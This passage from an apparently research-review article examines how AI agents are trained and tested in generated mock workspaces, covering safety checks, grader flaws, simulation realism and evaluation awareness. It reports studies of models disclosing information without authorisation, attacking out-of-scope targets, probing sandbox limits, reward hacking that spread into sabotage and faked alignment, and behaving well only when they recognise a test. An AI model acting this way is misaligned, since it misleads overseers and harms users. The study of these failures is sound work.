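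The models also differed in how strongly they responded to pressure. A harmful boss, with no other influence, raised GPT-5.2's rate of any misconduct from 30.0 to 74.8 per cent. The rate for HY-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, rose from 12.9 to 21.4 per cent. A test with neutral surroundings would have found a gap of 17 points between the two models, rather than the 53 points found with the harmful boss.

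Good influences didn't reliably cancel bad ones. When the researchers added a supportive boss and protective colleagues to a harmful memory, unauthorised disclosure rose by another 9.5 points. They point out that theories of human resentment and retaliation can't explain this. A reassuring message may not counteract a harmful memory, so a company may do better to inspect or clear the agent's memory.

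Each model attempted each task only once per set-up, so Workerville provides little evidence of how consistently a model behaves on a particular task. The large average effects are more reliable, because they combine many tasks and most appear in all six models. But Workerville's simulated office is simpler than a workplace where relationships develop over months.

### What a generated safety check covers

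Every ClawEnvKit task must have at least one safety check, but the generator can only create checks that forbid the agent from calling a particular tool or including particular words in its output. Neither type can express a rule such as "send the reminder only to people attending the meeting". The task requires sending email, so the generator can't forbid the email tool, and the harm depends on the recipient.

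A forbidden word may also be a poor sign of harm. The published database task includes "password" among its forbidden terms to stop the agent from leaking login details. An agent would fail for reporting "no password was exposed" but could pass after printing a password without labelling it.

On the full set of 1,040 tasks, safety scores ranged from 87.3 to 93.3 per cent across models and from 87.5 to 95.4 per cent across harnesses. At the lowest score, the agent broke a rule in about one task in eight. Li and colleagues describe the scores as near-perfect, but few employers would accept an assistant who broke rules that often if the violations were serious.

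The scores alone don't show how safely the agents behave. If most of the rules resemble the one against deleting events, a strong model should rarely have a reason to break them, so a violation in one task out of eight is surprisingly frequent. Some failures may be false alarms caused by forbidden words, and many passes may come from tasks that gave the agent no reason to do the forbidden thing. ClawEnvKit labels only 50 of the 1,040 tasks as "safety". Publishing separate results for the two types of check would help, as would having someone read a sample of the violations.

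ClawEnvKit could also allow a third type of safety check that restricts the details of a call. The generator writes the calendar and the contact list, so it has the information to list the permitted recipients. Code could then compare each email in the audit log with that list. This would catch an email to the wrong person, but someone would still have to add a rule against showing clients one another's addresses.

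### Scenarios generated to find misconduct

Other researchers use language models to create situations in which an agent might misbehave, then check whether it does. An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. It uses a language model to simulate tools, such as those for banking or email, so testers can try dangerous tools without building them. When the agent requests a bank transfer, for example, the model reads the tool's description and the earlier calls, then writes a plausible response. In an adversarial version, the model also steers events towards situations in which a mistake would cause serious harm.

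A second language model judges whether the agent did something risky. Ruan and colleagues had people review the failures that ToolEmu identified, and the reviewers found that 68.8 per cent would have been valid failures in the real world. The rest were misleading because the simulated events were unrealistic or the judge was wrong. The automatic judge found that the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of cases. If the same share of its failures were valid, the figure would drop to about 16 per cent, before adding any failures that the judge missed.

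In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for investigating how agents behave in simulated situations. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an agent discovering fraud at the company where it works. An auditor model then plays the user and the tools, adapting to the agent's replies. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for deception and other kinds of misconduct. In January 2026, Anthropic released a second version, which added scenarios and included measures intended to make them harder to recognise as tests.

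Petri is good at finding unexpected problems, but its auditor changes its approach during the conversation, so two agents may face quite different situations. Anthropic's Bloom, from December 2025, is better suited to measuring how often an agent shows one chosen behaviour. Its models analyse a description of the behaviour, then write many scenarios that could provoke it, run them and judge the transcripts. The main result is the share of scenarios in which the behaviour appeared clearly.

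Anthropic compared the ratings of Bloom's judge with human ratings of 40 transcripts. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.86, so the model and the human raters ranked the transcripts similarly. In another test, Anthropic gave some models unusual behaviours, and Bloom distinguished them from an ordinary model in nine cases out of ten. These results suggest that Bloom can recognise misconduct when it occurs. They don't show that its scenarios resemble situations an agent will meet at work, so its rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting the number of incidents.

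Simulation is especially useful for testing misconduct that would be too dangerous to allow on real systems. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks did no real damage because the whole environment was simulated.

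These figures count completed attacks, so they combine a model's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed. Astra may have tried more often, or succeeded more often when it tried. Counting attempts separately would show which. The tests also ran without the usual safeguards, so 29.2 per cent isn't an estimate of what the public version would do.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent misbehaved, even with a full record of the run. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 made 1,471 direct requests to local services in the Codex harness and 25 in OpenClaw. Li, Choe and colleagues treat these as attempts to get around the sandbox's limits. But agents in ClawsBench also use direct requests to reach the mail and calendar services, so some of the 1,471 may have been clumsy attempts to do the assigned task. The target of each request is better evidence of misconduct than the total number of requests.

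### How many clean runs are enough?

Some violations are so rare that a small test will probably miss them. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

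After 300 runs without a violation, an agent could still break the rule about once in every hundred runs. At that rate, an agent that did 100 similar jobs a day might break the rule about once a day.

| Independent runs without a violation | Violation rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 24 | Up to about 12% |
| 300 | Up to about 1% |
| 1,040 | Up to about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% |

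The best argument for generating safety tests automatically is that it makes large-scale testing practical. At two hours per task, a person would need 6,000 hours to write 3,000 scenarios. At ClawEnvKit's cost of about 8 cents per task, a model could write them for around $240. Running and grading them would cost more, but a company could afford it.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that the runs are independent. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times measures how consistently an agent behaves in that scenario, and changing the names or dates adds little information. ClawEnvKit's benchmark has ten variants for each of 104 Claw-Eval scenarios, so in the worst case 1,040 runs without a violation would provide only as much evidence as 104 independent runs, and a violation rate of nearly 3 per cent would remain plausible.

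The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every violation. If it missed 44 per cent of them, as the LLM judge did in Claw-Eval, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs would rise from 1 to about 1.8 per cent. Spending part of the budget on better records could therefore help as much as adding hundreds of scenarios.

Adding scenarios is most useful when they differ in ways that could change the agent's behaviour. We would learn almost nothing about how an agent handles group emails from three thousand tasks that forbid deleting calendar events. Workerville places each hand-written task in 16 different set-ups, which seems a better use of scale. A generator could extend this by varying the job, the source of pressure and the opportunity for harm, while people check that each scenario is plausible and that the grader can recognise the harm.

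## Training and testing with the same generator

ClawGym draws its benchmark and its training material from the same pool of generated tasks. This saves a lot of work, but it makes a good test result harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned patterns specific to the generator as well as how to do the tasks.

### Why training needs workspaces that reset

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the higher ones. This takes many attempts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran 1,024 separate copies of their environments at every training step and trained each model for up to 96 steps, or about 98,000 attempts. Their system, Agent World Model, has generated 1,000 imitation applications, such as shops and travel sites, each with its own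 database, about 35 tools and ten tasks.

Agents couldn't make 98,000 attempts on real shops and mailboxes, because each attempt has to start from the same data and a real service won't restore deleted messages or cancel test orders. Many services also block automated visitors. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that live websites blocked its agents about 40 per cent of the time during training, until the team used a browser service designed to avoid such blocks. Hand-built environments can be reset, but there are too few of them. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has only three.

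A language model could also simulate the application by making up its responses, as in ToolEmu. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, using the same tasks and tools. They then tested the trained models on BFCLv3, a tool-use benchmark that other researchers built. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8 without extra training, 52.5 after training in the simulation, and 65.9 after training on applications made of real code. Invented responses can contradict one another, which may explain why the simulation didn't help.

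The training program repeats a simple loop. It picks a task, starts several fresh copies of the workspace, and lets the model attempt the task once in each. These attempts are called rollouts. A grader scores the rollouts, and the program updates the model before moving on to other tasks. A common method for the update, group relative policy optimization, compares rollouts of the same task with one another. If rollout $k$ gets a reward of $R^{(k)}$, its advantage is

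$$A^{(k)} = \frac{R^{(k)} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. The update makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that three of eight attempts at the sales report score 1 and the other five score 0. Each success then has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure has −0.77. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the task. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore preferred training tasks that their model solved about half the time. In Agent World Model, about a quarter of the training tasks were too hard for the models to solve even once, so those tasks probably taught them little.

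### ClawGym's training and its results

Bai and colleagues relied mainly on a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. Two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1, attempted the generated tasks in OpenClaw while a program recorded every exchange between the harness and the model. The researchers kept the 24,500 runs that scored above a threshold, which averaged 16 tool calls each, and used them to train three smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 series.

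The best threshold was only 0.5, so the models learned from some runs that had failed nearly half of the checks. Bai and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold throws away useful examples, such as runs in which the teacher recovered from a mistake but didn't finish everything.

They tested the trained models on ClawGym-Bench, their own 200 tasks, and on 30 tasks from PinchBench, the outside test for OpenClaw agents. They also trained models on tasks from only one of ClawGym's two generation routes, which start from an imaginary user or from OpenClaw skills. The table gives the scores out of 100:

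| Training tasks | Qwen3-8B, ClawGym-Bench | Qwen3-8B, PinchBench | Qwen3-30B-A3B, ClawGym-Bench | Qwen3-30B-A3B, PinchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 55.6 |
| From imaginary users | 49.4 | 73.5 | 53.7 | 84.9 |
| From skills | 49.1 | 68.2 | 52.3 | 80.1 |
| From both | 50.2 | 75.7 | 56.8 | 86.0 |

Bai and colleagues report relative gains for Qwen3-8B of 38.90 per cent on PinchBench and 43.46 per cent on ClawGym-Bench, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B of 54.68 and 25.96 per cent. In percentage points, the smaller model gained 21.2 and 15.2, and the larger one 30.4 and 11.7. These improvements are still large, but a reader who mistook the 43.46 per cent for percentage points would overestimate that gain almost threefold.

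Either route alone produces most of the improvement. Combining them raises the score by 0.8 to 3.2 points over the imaginary-user route alone. On PinchBench, the extra 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B amount to less than one task. The evidence that the routes complement each other is therefore weak, although the combination scored highest in all four comparisons.

Fine-tuning alone produced all the scores in the table. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 2,000 of the generated tasks, with eight rollouts per task in parallel sandboxes. They started with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model and their fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model. Both models improved on ClawGym-Bench, but the published results are training curves based on code checks alone. They don't show whether the models also improved on PinchBench.

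The fine-tuning scores may also be slightly too high. Bai and colleagues compared thresholds and training lengths by their results on ClawGym-Bench and PinchBench. If they used these comparisons to choose the final settings, they tuned the models to both tests. A third set of tasks, used only for choosing settings, would have avoided this.

### How the test tasks were chosen

To build ClawGym-Bench, Bai and colleagues excluded any task they had used for training. A strong agent and a smaller one then attempted each remaining task four times. A task remained a candidate if the strong agent's average score was at least 0.2, the smaller agent's was no more than 0.6, and the strong agent's was higher.

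GPT-5.4 checked the remaining tasks for faults, and human reviewers decided whether to keep, revise or reject each one. The researchers also confirmed that full marks were possible on every task, using either a successful run by a strong agent or a solution prepared by a person. This rules out many of the impossible tasks that cause problems elsewhere.

Some of the spread in ClawGym-Bench scores comes from how Bai and colleagues selected the tasks. They removed every task on which the smaller agent matched the strong one, then took the range of model scores, from 35.0 to 77.8, as evidence that the benchmark distinguishes between levels of ability.

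### What a model can learn from its generator

Excluding the training tasks from the test prevents a model from just remembering answers, but the test still isn't independent of the training, because GPT-5 wrote the requests, files and graders for both sets. A model trained on thousands of these tasks can learn what kinds of requests GPT-5 usually writes and how its graders usually check the results.

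In the three ClawGym-Bench tasks that Bai and colleagues describe in detail, the agent's source files are always in a folder called "input". A model trained on such tasks may learn to look there first, which would save time on the benchmark but wouldn't help a user who keeps invoices in a downloads folder. A model can also learn the generator's misunderstandings. If GPT-5's graders regularly ignored returns when calculating net sales, a model could learn to do the same and get full marks on the test.

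A gain on ClawGym-Bench may therefore come partly from generally useful skills and partly from familiarity that helps only on GPT-5's tasks. The score alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

PinchBench provides some evidence that the two models learned more than the generator's habits, since both gained more points there than on ClawGym-Bench, even though other people designed its tasks. But 30 tasks are a small sample, and the scores may not reflect general ability at office work. The trained 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 on PinchBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.4, yet it was 21 points behind Opus on ClawGym-Bench and is unlikely to be the better office assistant. PinchBench scores may depend on something narrower, such as knowing the routines of OpenClaw, the harness in which Bai and colleagues both trained and tested their models.

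Yu and colleagues measured how much the harness matters. They trained two copies of a Qwen3-30B-A3B model on the same tasks. One practised only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw, and the other practised in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The researchers then tested both on Claw-Eval:

| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
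| In ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| In all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw helped a little in the two unfamiliar harnesses. But in Codex, the model that had trained there scored almost twice as high as the one that hadn't. Agents learn a good deal about the setting they train in, which includes the generator's style.

Training on a narrow range of settings can even make a model perform worse. When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a model on only ten of their generated applications, its results on outside tests became much worse. Training on 100 applications improved the results substantially, and training on 526 improved them further.

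### Keeping the test separate

Testers can separate training from testing to different degrees. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows the mildest form. The researchers trained models to operate a web browser, partly on six imitation websites for purposes such as email, calendars and scheduling. A coding agent built the sites from recordings of people using real ones, and people reviewed each site over several rounds. A language model then proposed training tasks and test tasks in separate phases, and the researchers removed any overlap between the two.

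The test gave Fara-1.5's 9-billion-parameter model new tasks on the same six websites it had trained on. It completed 71.8 per cent of the tasks, close to the 79.4 per cent completed by the GPT-5.4 agent it had learned from. The result shows that the model had learned to use these six sites, but it might still struggle with a site whose menus work differently.

A stricter design leaves a whole kind of work out of training and uses it only for testing. For example, an agent could practise on email and spreadsheets and then be tested on calendars and refunds. Such a test can expose gaps in training, as it did for Agent World Model, whose training included no cases in which the agent should refuse to use a tool. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose by 12 points, but its score for avoiding invented answers and tool calls fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang, Xu and colleagues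 think this happened because their training penalised replies that weren't properly formed tool calls. More test tasks from the same generator would have missed the problem, because none of them would have required a refusal either.

It can be hard to decide whether a test involves a new kind of work. Gao and colleagues, at Apple, trained MintAct to operate phones, desktop computers and websites. It scored 48.9 on OSWorld-Verified, a test on a simulated desktop, and 67.0 on AndroidWorld, a test on a simulated phone. Other researchers had built both tests, but MintAct had trained on thousands of new tasks in the same simulated desktop and phone, so it had already used many of the applications. It scored 39.1 on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. That setting was less familiar, because MintAct's web training used recorded and generated sites. The three tests differ in difficulty, so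 the lower score doesn't show how much familiarity helped. Leaving some desktop applications out of training and comparing the results on those with the results on the rest would give a better estimate.

The most convincing option is a test by people who had no part in the training. The following table compares gains on a system's own test with gains on outside ones, in percentage points:

| System | Own test | Outside tests |
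|---|---|---|
| ClawGym, 8B | +15.2 | PinchBench +21.2 |
| ClawGym, 30B | +11.7 | PinchBench +30.4 |
| Fara-1.5, 9B (compared with the older Fara-7B) | +53.0 | Online-Mind2Web +29.3, WebVoyager +13.1 |
| Agent World Model, 8B | – | BFCLv3 +12.1, τ²-bench +7.0, MCP-Universe +4.5 |
| OpenForge-Claw, 30B | – | Claw-Eval Pass^3 +17.4, QwenClawBench +11.9, MCPAtlas +15.7 |

A dash means the system has no comparable score on its own tasks. Gains on different tests aren't strictly comparable, because a point may be easier to earn on one than on another. Still, every system showed gains on tests that others had built, so training on generated tasks evidently teaches something generally useful.

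Fara-1.5 is the only system in the table whose gain was much larger on its own test than on outside tests. A model that had learned its way around six particular sites would show this pattern. Each ClawGym task, by contrast, comes with different files. However, the gain compares two generations of models, and the earlier one, Fara-7B, had never trained on the six sites. Most of Fara-1.5's training data also came from live websites, so its gains on outside tests are only weak evidence about the effect of training on imitation sites.

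In another, more direct test of the imitation sites, Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four real websites, including GitHub and Apple's, and trained a model on tasks in the copies. On the real sites, the model completed 83.4 per cent of its tasks, compared with 73.4 per cent for a model without this training. The gain is encouraging, but the first model also had more training data. The researchers could find out whether copies of these four sites were necessary by giving the second model the same amount of extra practice on copies of other sites.

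An outside test also stops being independent if it has influenced the training tasks. EnvScaler, another generator, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench from 26.4 to 39.4, a larger gain than Agent World Model produced, but lowered its score on BFCLv3 from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler built its environments from existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-bench. They are describing a competitor and don't demonstrate the overlap, but the difference between the two results is a good reason to use more than one outside test.

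Two independent generators would make it possible to measure the effect of shared habits. Researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks from generator A and another on the same number from generator B, then run both copies on both generators' tests. If $g_{AB}$ is the gain on B's test after training on A's tasks, the average advantage of training and testing with the same generator is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(g_{AA} - g_{BA}) + (g_{BB} - g_{AB})\big].$$

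Each bracket compares two models on the same test, so a difference in difficulty between the tests doesn't distort the result. Suppose that training on A's tasks raises the score on A's test by 15 points, and training on B's tasks raises it by 11. On B's test, suppose that training on B's tasks raises the score by 12 points, and training on A's tasks raises it by 9. Then $h$ is 3.5 points. ClawGym and ClawEnvKit would make a good pair because their graders are very different. Also running the trained models on Claw-Eval would show how much of the gain carries over to human-curated tasks.

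### Why a weak grader does more harm in training

A grader's mistake in a test makes one score wrong, and someone can correct it later, but the same mistake in training changes the model. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any file called sales_report.csv. In eight rollouts, seven agents try to merge the tables and fail to save the file, while one saves an empty file with the right name. The empty file scores 1, and its advantage is 2.65, about twice that of each successful attempt in the earlier example. Because the formula gives rare successes especially large advantages, the model can quickly learn a shortcut that a single agent found by chance. If the generator makes the same mistake in hundreds of graders, training can reinforce the shortcut across hundreds of tasks.

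Yu and colleagues therefore put more work into graders for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they had to judge each recorded run only once, to decide whether it was good enough to imitate, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge. For reinforcement learning, an agent wrote a grading script, another model attempted the task, and a second agent examined the attempt and fixed any faults in the task or the grader. This cycle repeated until the task passed every check.

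| Kind of task | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| With a tested grader | $4.36 | 16.1 minutes |
| Without one | $0.86 | 5.2 minutes |

The total for the 343 tasks that Yu and colleagues used in reinforcement learning is about $1,500 instead of $300. At the same rate, tested graders for all 13,500 ClawGym tasks would cost nearly $59,000, which helps explain why large collections rely on cheaper checks.

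After fine-tuning, the model passed 52.1 per cent of Claw-Eval's general tasks at least once in three attempts and 21.7 per cent in all three. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 55.9 and 31.7 per cent. The model could do only a few more tasks, but it did them much more consistently. It also checked its own work more often. Recovery from errors improved but remained its weakest skill. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an existing model of similar size, passed 30.4 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts without this training, although it did worse on the other two outside tests.

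Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with untested graders, so their results don't show what the extra money bought. Wang, Xu and colleagues did compare graders. They trained models with an LLM judge that saw only the agent's run, with code that compared the database before and after, and with a judge that received the code's findings as well as the run:

| Grader used in training | BFCLv3, 4B | BFCLv3, 14B | τ²-bench, 4B | τ²-bench, 14B |
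|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 36.7 |
| Judge alone | 51.9 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 31.0 |
| Code alone | 55.7 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.5 |
| Judge with the code's findings | 64.5 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 39.0 |

The combined grader produced the best model in every column. When the grader was code alone or a judge alone, the 14-billion-parameter model became worse at τ²-bench than before training. Code alone can reject good work when the generated application has a bug, and a judge alone can pass an agent that only claims to have changed the database. The drop on τ²-bench may have other causes, since its tasks involve conversations with customers and the training tasks don't. But all three graders scored the same kind of tasks, so the differences between the resulting models are good evidence that grading quality matters.

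Crashes cause a similar problem. If the harness fails after an agent has done most of a job correctly, a score of zero would teach the model to avoid the correct steps. Yu and colleagues discard these runs, which seems sensible as long as agents can't trigger a crash to escape a low score.

Training with a flawed grader may also change how a model behaves outside the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic training environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

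Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable all worked better. When told this, the model still took the shortcuts, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared, perhaps because the model no longer associated the shortcuts with bad behaviour.

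The researchers deliberately taught their model how to cheat and chose environments that it could exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently, which shows that advanced models still do this, but not that faulty training graders caused it. Developers who train agents on generated workspaces could look for the effect by running a safety test such as ClawsBench before and after training. Chat-style tests wouldn't be enough, because the model in the experiment had learned to pass them.

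## Do results in mock workspaces carry over to real use?

Many of the scores in earlier sections come from agents that emailed invented people through mock mail servers. A company that buys an agent wants to know how it will handle real customers and a mailbox with ten years of messages. Li and colleagues argue that mock services are a good enough substitute for real ones, so an agent's score on ClawEnvKit should carry over to real use.

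### The argument for mock services

The argument that results carry over has two premises. First, a mock service has the same interface as the real one, with the same request addresses, parameters and reply format. Second, the interface determines which skills an agent needs, such as choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and recovering from errors. If both are true, an agent that can send a message through the mock Gmail can also send one through the real Gmail.

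The first premise is only roughly true. When ClawEnvKit needs a new service, it prompts the model to write a "simplified" one with four to seven functions, while the real Gmail has dozens. When an agent requests the messages in an inbox, Gmail returns a page of message identifiers, and the agent has to make further calls to read the messages. Many agents reach Gmail through a connector that hides such details, and a mock service could copy the connector exactly. But real connectors change and require a login. Li and colleagues accept these two gaps and say that neither affects the core skills they want to measure.

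The second premise is weaker, because an agent can face much harder decisions in real use, even with the same interface. A search for "Luis" in a mock contact list returns one person, but in a large company it might return nine, two of whom have left, and the agent has to work out which one the user means. Services can also have effects that aren't clear from the format of a request. Some calendars automatically email an invitation to everyone on a new event, so an agent that then sends its own emails notifies them twice.

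Li and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of limitations, calling mock services the most significant gap between ClawEnvKit and real deployment. They also warn that an agent may do well by exploiting the predictability of mock responses. For example, if an agent has only used a mail server that accepts every address, it may never learn to check for bounced messages. The risk is greatest for agents that were trained as well as tested on mock services.

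They also defend mock services on the grounds that they found no grading errors in the 52 low-scoring runs they inspected, and that the large and small versions of their benchmark give similar scores. Even if both claims hold, despite the doubts raised earlier, neither is evidence that results carry over to real use. Correct grading of an agent's work in a mock office doesn't show how the agent would behave in a real one. The two versions also run on the same mock services, so their similar scores don't show whether an agent would score similarly on real services.

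These objections apply equally to human-curated tasks on mock services, such as Claw-Eval's. A human author can write a more sensible request, but the mock mailbox still contains fewer emails than a real one.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) tested something close to the first premise. It took 50 recorded exchanges with Lark, a workplace application, half successful and half failed. It reconstructed the state of the account before each exchange, loaded it into simulated versions of 14 Lark tools, and compared their replies with the recorded ones. The simulated tools reproduced Lark's error codes and the structure of its replies. They scored about three times as high as a simpler simulation on two measures of textual similarity.

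The mock tools did better than a simple simulation, but they may still be distinguishable from the real ones, and the test used only 50 exchanges, fewer than four per tool. Still, developers of other mock services should run this check. It doesn't test the second premise, because the researchers deliberately gave both versions the same data.

### What comparisons with the real world have found

Direct comparisons are rare, partly because live business software is hard to test on. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), live tools limit the number of requests, often have no separate version for testing, and expose real customers' data to unintended changes.

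The best available comparison involves websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) is a benchmark of tedious online chores on simulated sites. Its developers also wrote 70 chores for real websites and ran three models on both:

| Model | Simulated sites | Real sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |

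The three models ranked in the same order on the real chores as on the simulated ones, but the two stronger models scored about a third lower. GPT-4o's gain amounts to one or two tasks. The real chores weren't copies of the simulated ones, so they may just have been harder. All three models are also now old.

The websites may explain much of the drop. The developers report that many sites blocked the agents for security reasons. If the sites had blocked 35 per cent of the chores at random, GPT-5's score would have fallen from 48.3 to 31.4 per cent and Gemini's from 36.8 to 23.9, very close to their actual scores. That rate is plausible, since live sites blocked Yu and colleagues' agents about 40 per cent of the time. As *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits or the site's restrictions. The user's chore remains undone either way,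 but a better model would help only with the agent's limits.

*ClawBench* (2026), a set of 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 does substantially worse there than on existing web benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different tasks, so this comparison has the same weakness. *WebForge* (2026) suggests that such gaps also arise because simulated sites usually lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are. However, live tests go out of date. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12 per cent of sampled tasks on real websites had expired within a year.

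Simulated people cause errors too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench's retail tasks. The customers were either language models or real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with tests using real people, the simulations underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so testers can't correct the scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than the real ones. Claw-Eval's dialogue tasks use a simulated client and probably have similar errors.

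*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found consistently higher rates of unsafe conduct in benchmarks with more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and graders, so realism may not be the cause. Still, a low rate of unsafe conduct in a mock workspace can't safely be treated as an upper limit on the rate in a real one.

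No published study seems to have run the same agents on the same office tasks in both mock services and real accounts, or to have checked whether benchmark scores predict how agents perform after a company starts using them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the fidelity of test environments as under-researched and leaves the match between simulation and reality to future work.

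In a fairly simple first study, researchers could open test accounts on a real mail and calendar service, load ClawEnvKit's fixtures into them, block email to outside addresses, and run 100 tasks both there and in the mock workspace. Since the tasks and data would be the same, any consistent difference in results would come from the service. Researchers could then add several thousand old messages to both mailboxes and repeat the tasks to measure the effect of a real history.

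Until someone does this, mock results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will succeed. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison requires only that the candidates face matched conditions, and that controlled and live tests complement each other. A manager who sees one agent beat another by 15 points in a mock office has a reason to try the higher-scoring agent first, but if it scored 80 per cent, she shouldn't expect it to handle 80 per cent of her staff's requests.

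### When a model recognises the test

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Artificial workspaces contain many clues. In ClawEnvKit's reminder task, for example, the mailbox contains two emails, the contact list has six people, and the task concerns a week in January 2024. Tests of misconduct often add a temptation. If a workspace has only a few files, and one contains an unprotected password while another gives a motive for using it, a capable model may well suspect that someone planted them.

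If a model detects signs that a workspace is fake, this should affect its safety results more than its completion results. It still has to merge the tables to score well on a task with invented sales figures, but it can pass an honesty test by being honest only during the test.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. They can also show the model records of tests and of real use and ask which is which. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), runs test scenarios and tasks from real deployments in the same simulation software. If a model recognises the test scenarios but not the real tasks, the clue is in the scenarios. If it is suspicious of both, the simulated environment is probably the cause.

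Another method is to look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that such signals can reflect the prompt's format rather than awareness, and cites advice to combine several measures. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

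Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied the problem with OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned being evaluated in 0.9 per cent of samples and o3 in 2.3 per cent. After training meant to reduce scheming, or covert misconduct, the rates rose to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini and 4.5 per cent for o3. The researchers also compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run, and the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. That run included no safety training, so a model can become more aware of tests just by becoming more capable.

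Awareness of being tested also affects how models behave. When Apollo removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, the model's rate of scheming rose from 13 to 24 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the distortion could be. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs and always behaves well in those. If testers observe misconduct in a share $r$ of all runs, the rate among runs in which the model suspects nothing is

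$$r_{\text{unaware}} = \frac{r}{1-a}.$$

If the observed rate of misbehaviour is 8 per cent and the model is aware of the test in 20 per cent of runs, the formula gives a rate of 10 per cent when it is unaware. If the model is aware in 80 per cent of runs, that figure rises to 40 per cent. The formula probably gives too high a figure, because models don't always behave well when they recognise a test. But it shows why awareness in a few per cent of runs has little effect on the result, while awareness in 80 per cent makes a good safety score nearly useless.

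### Does a more realistic test change conduct?

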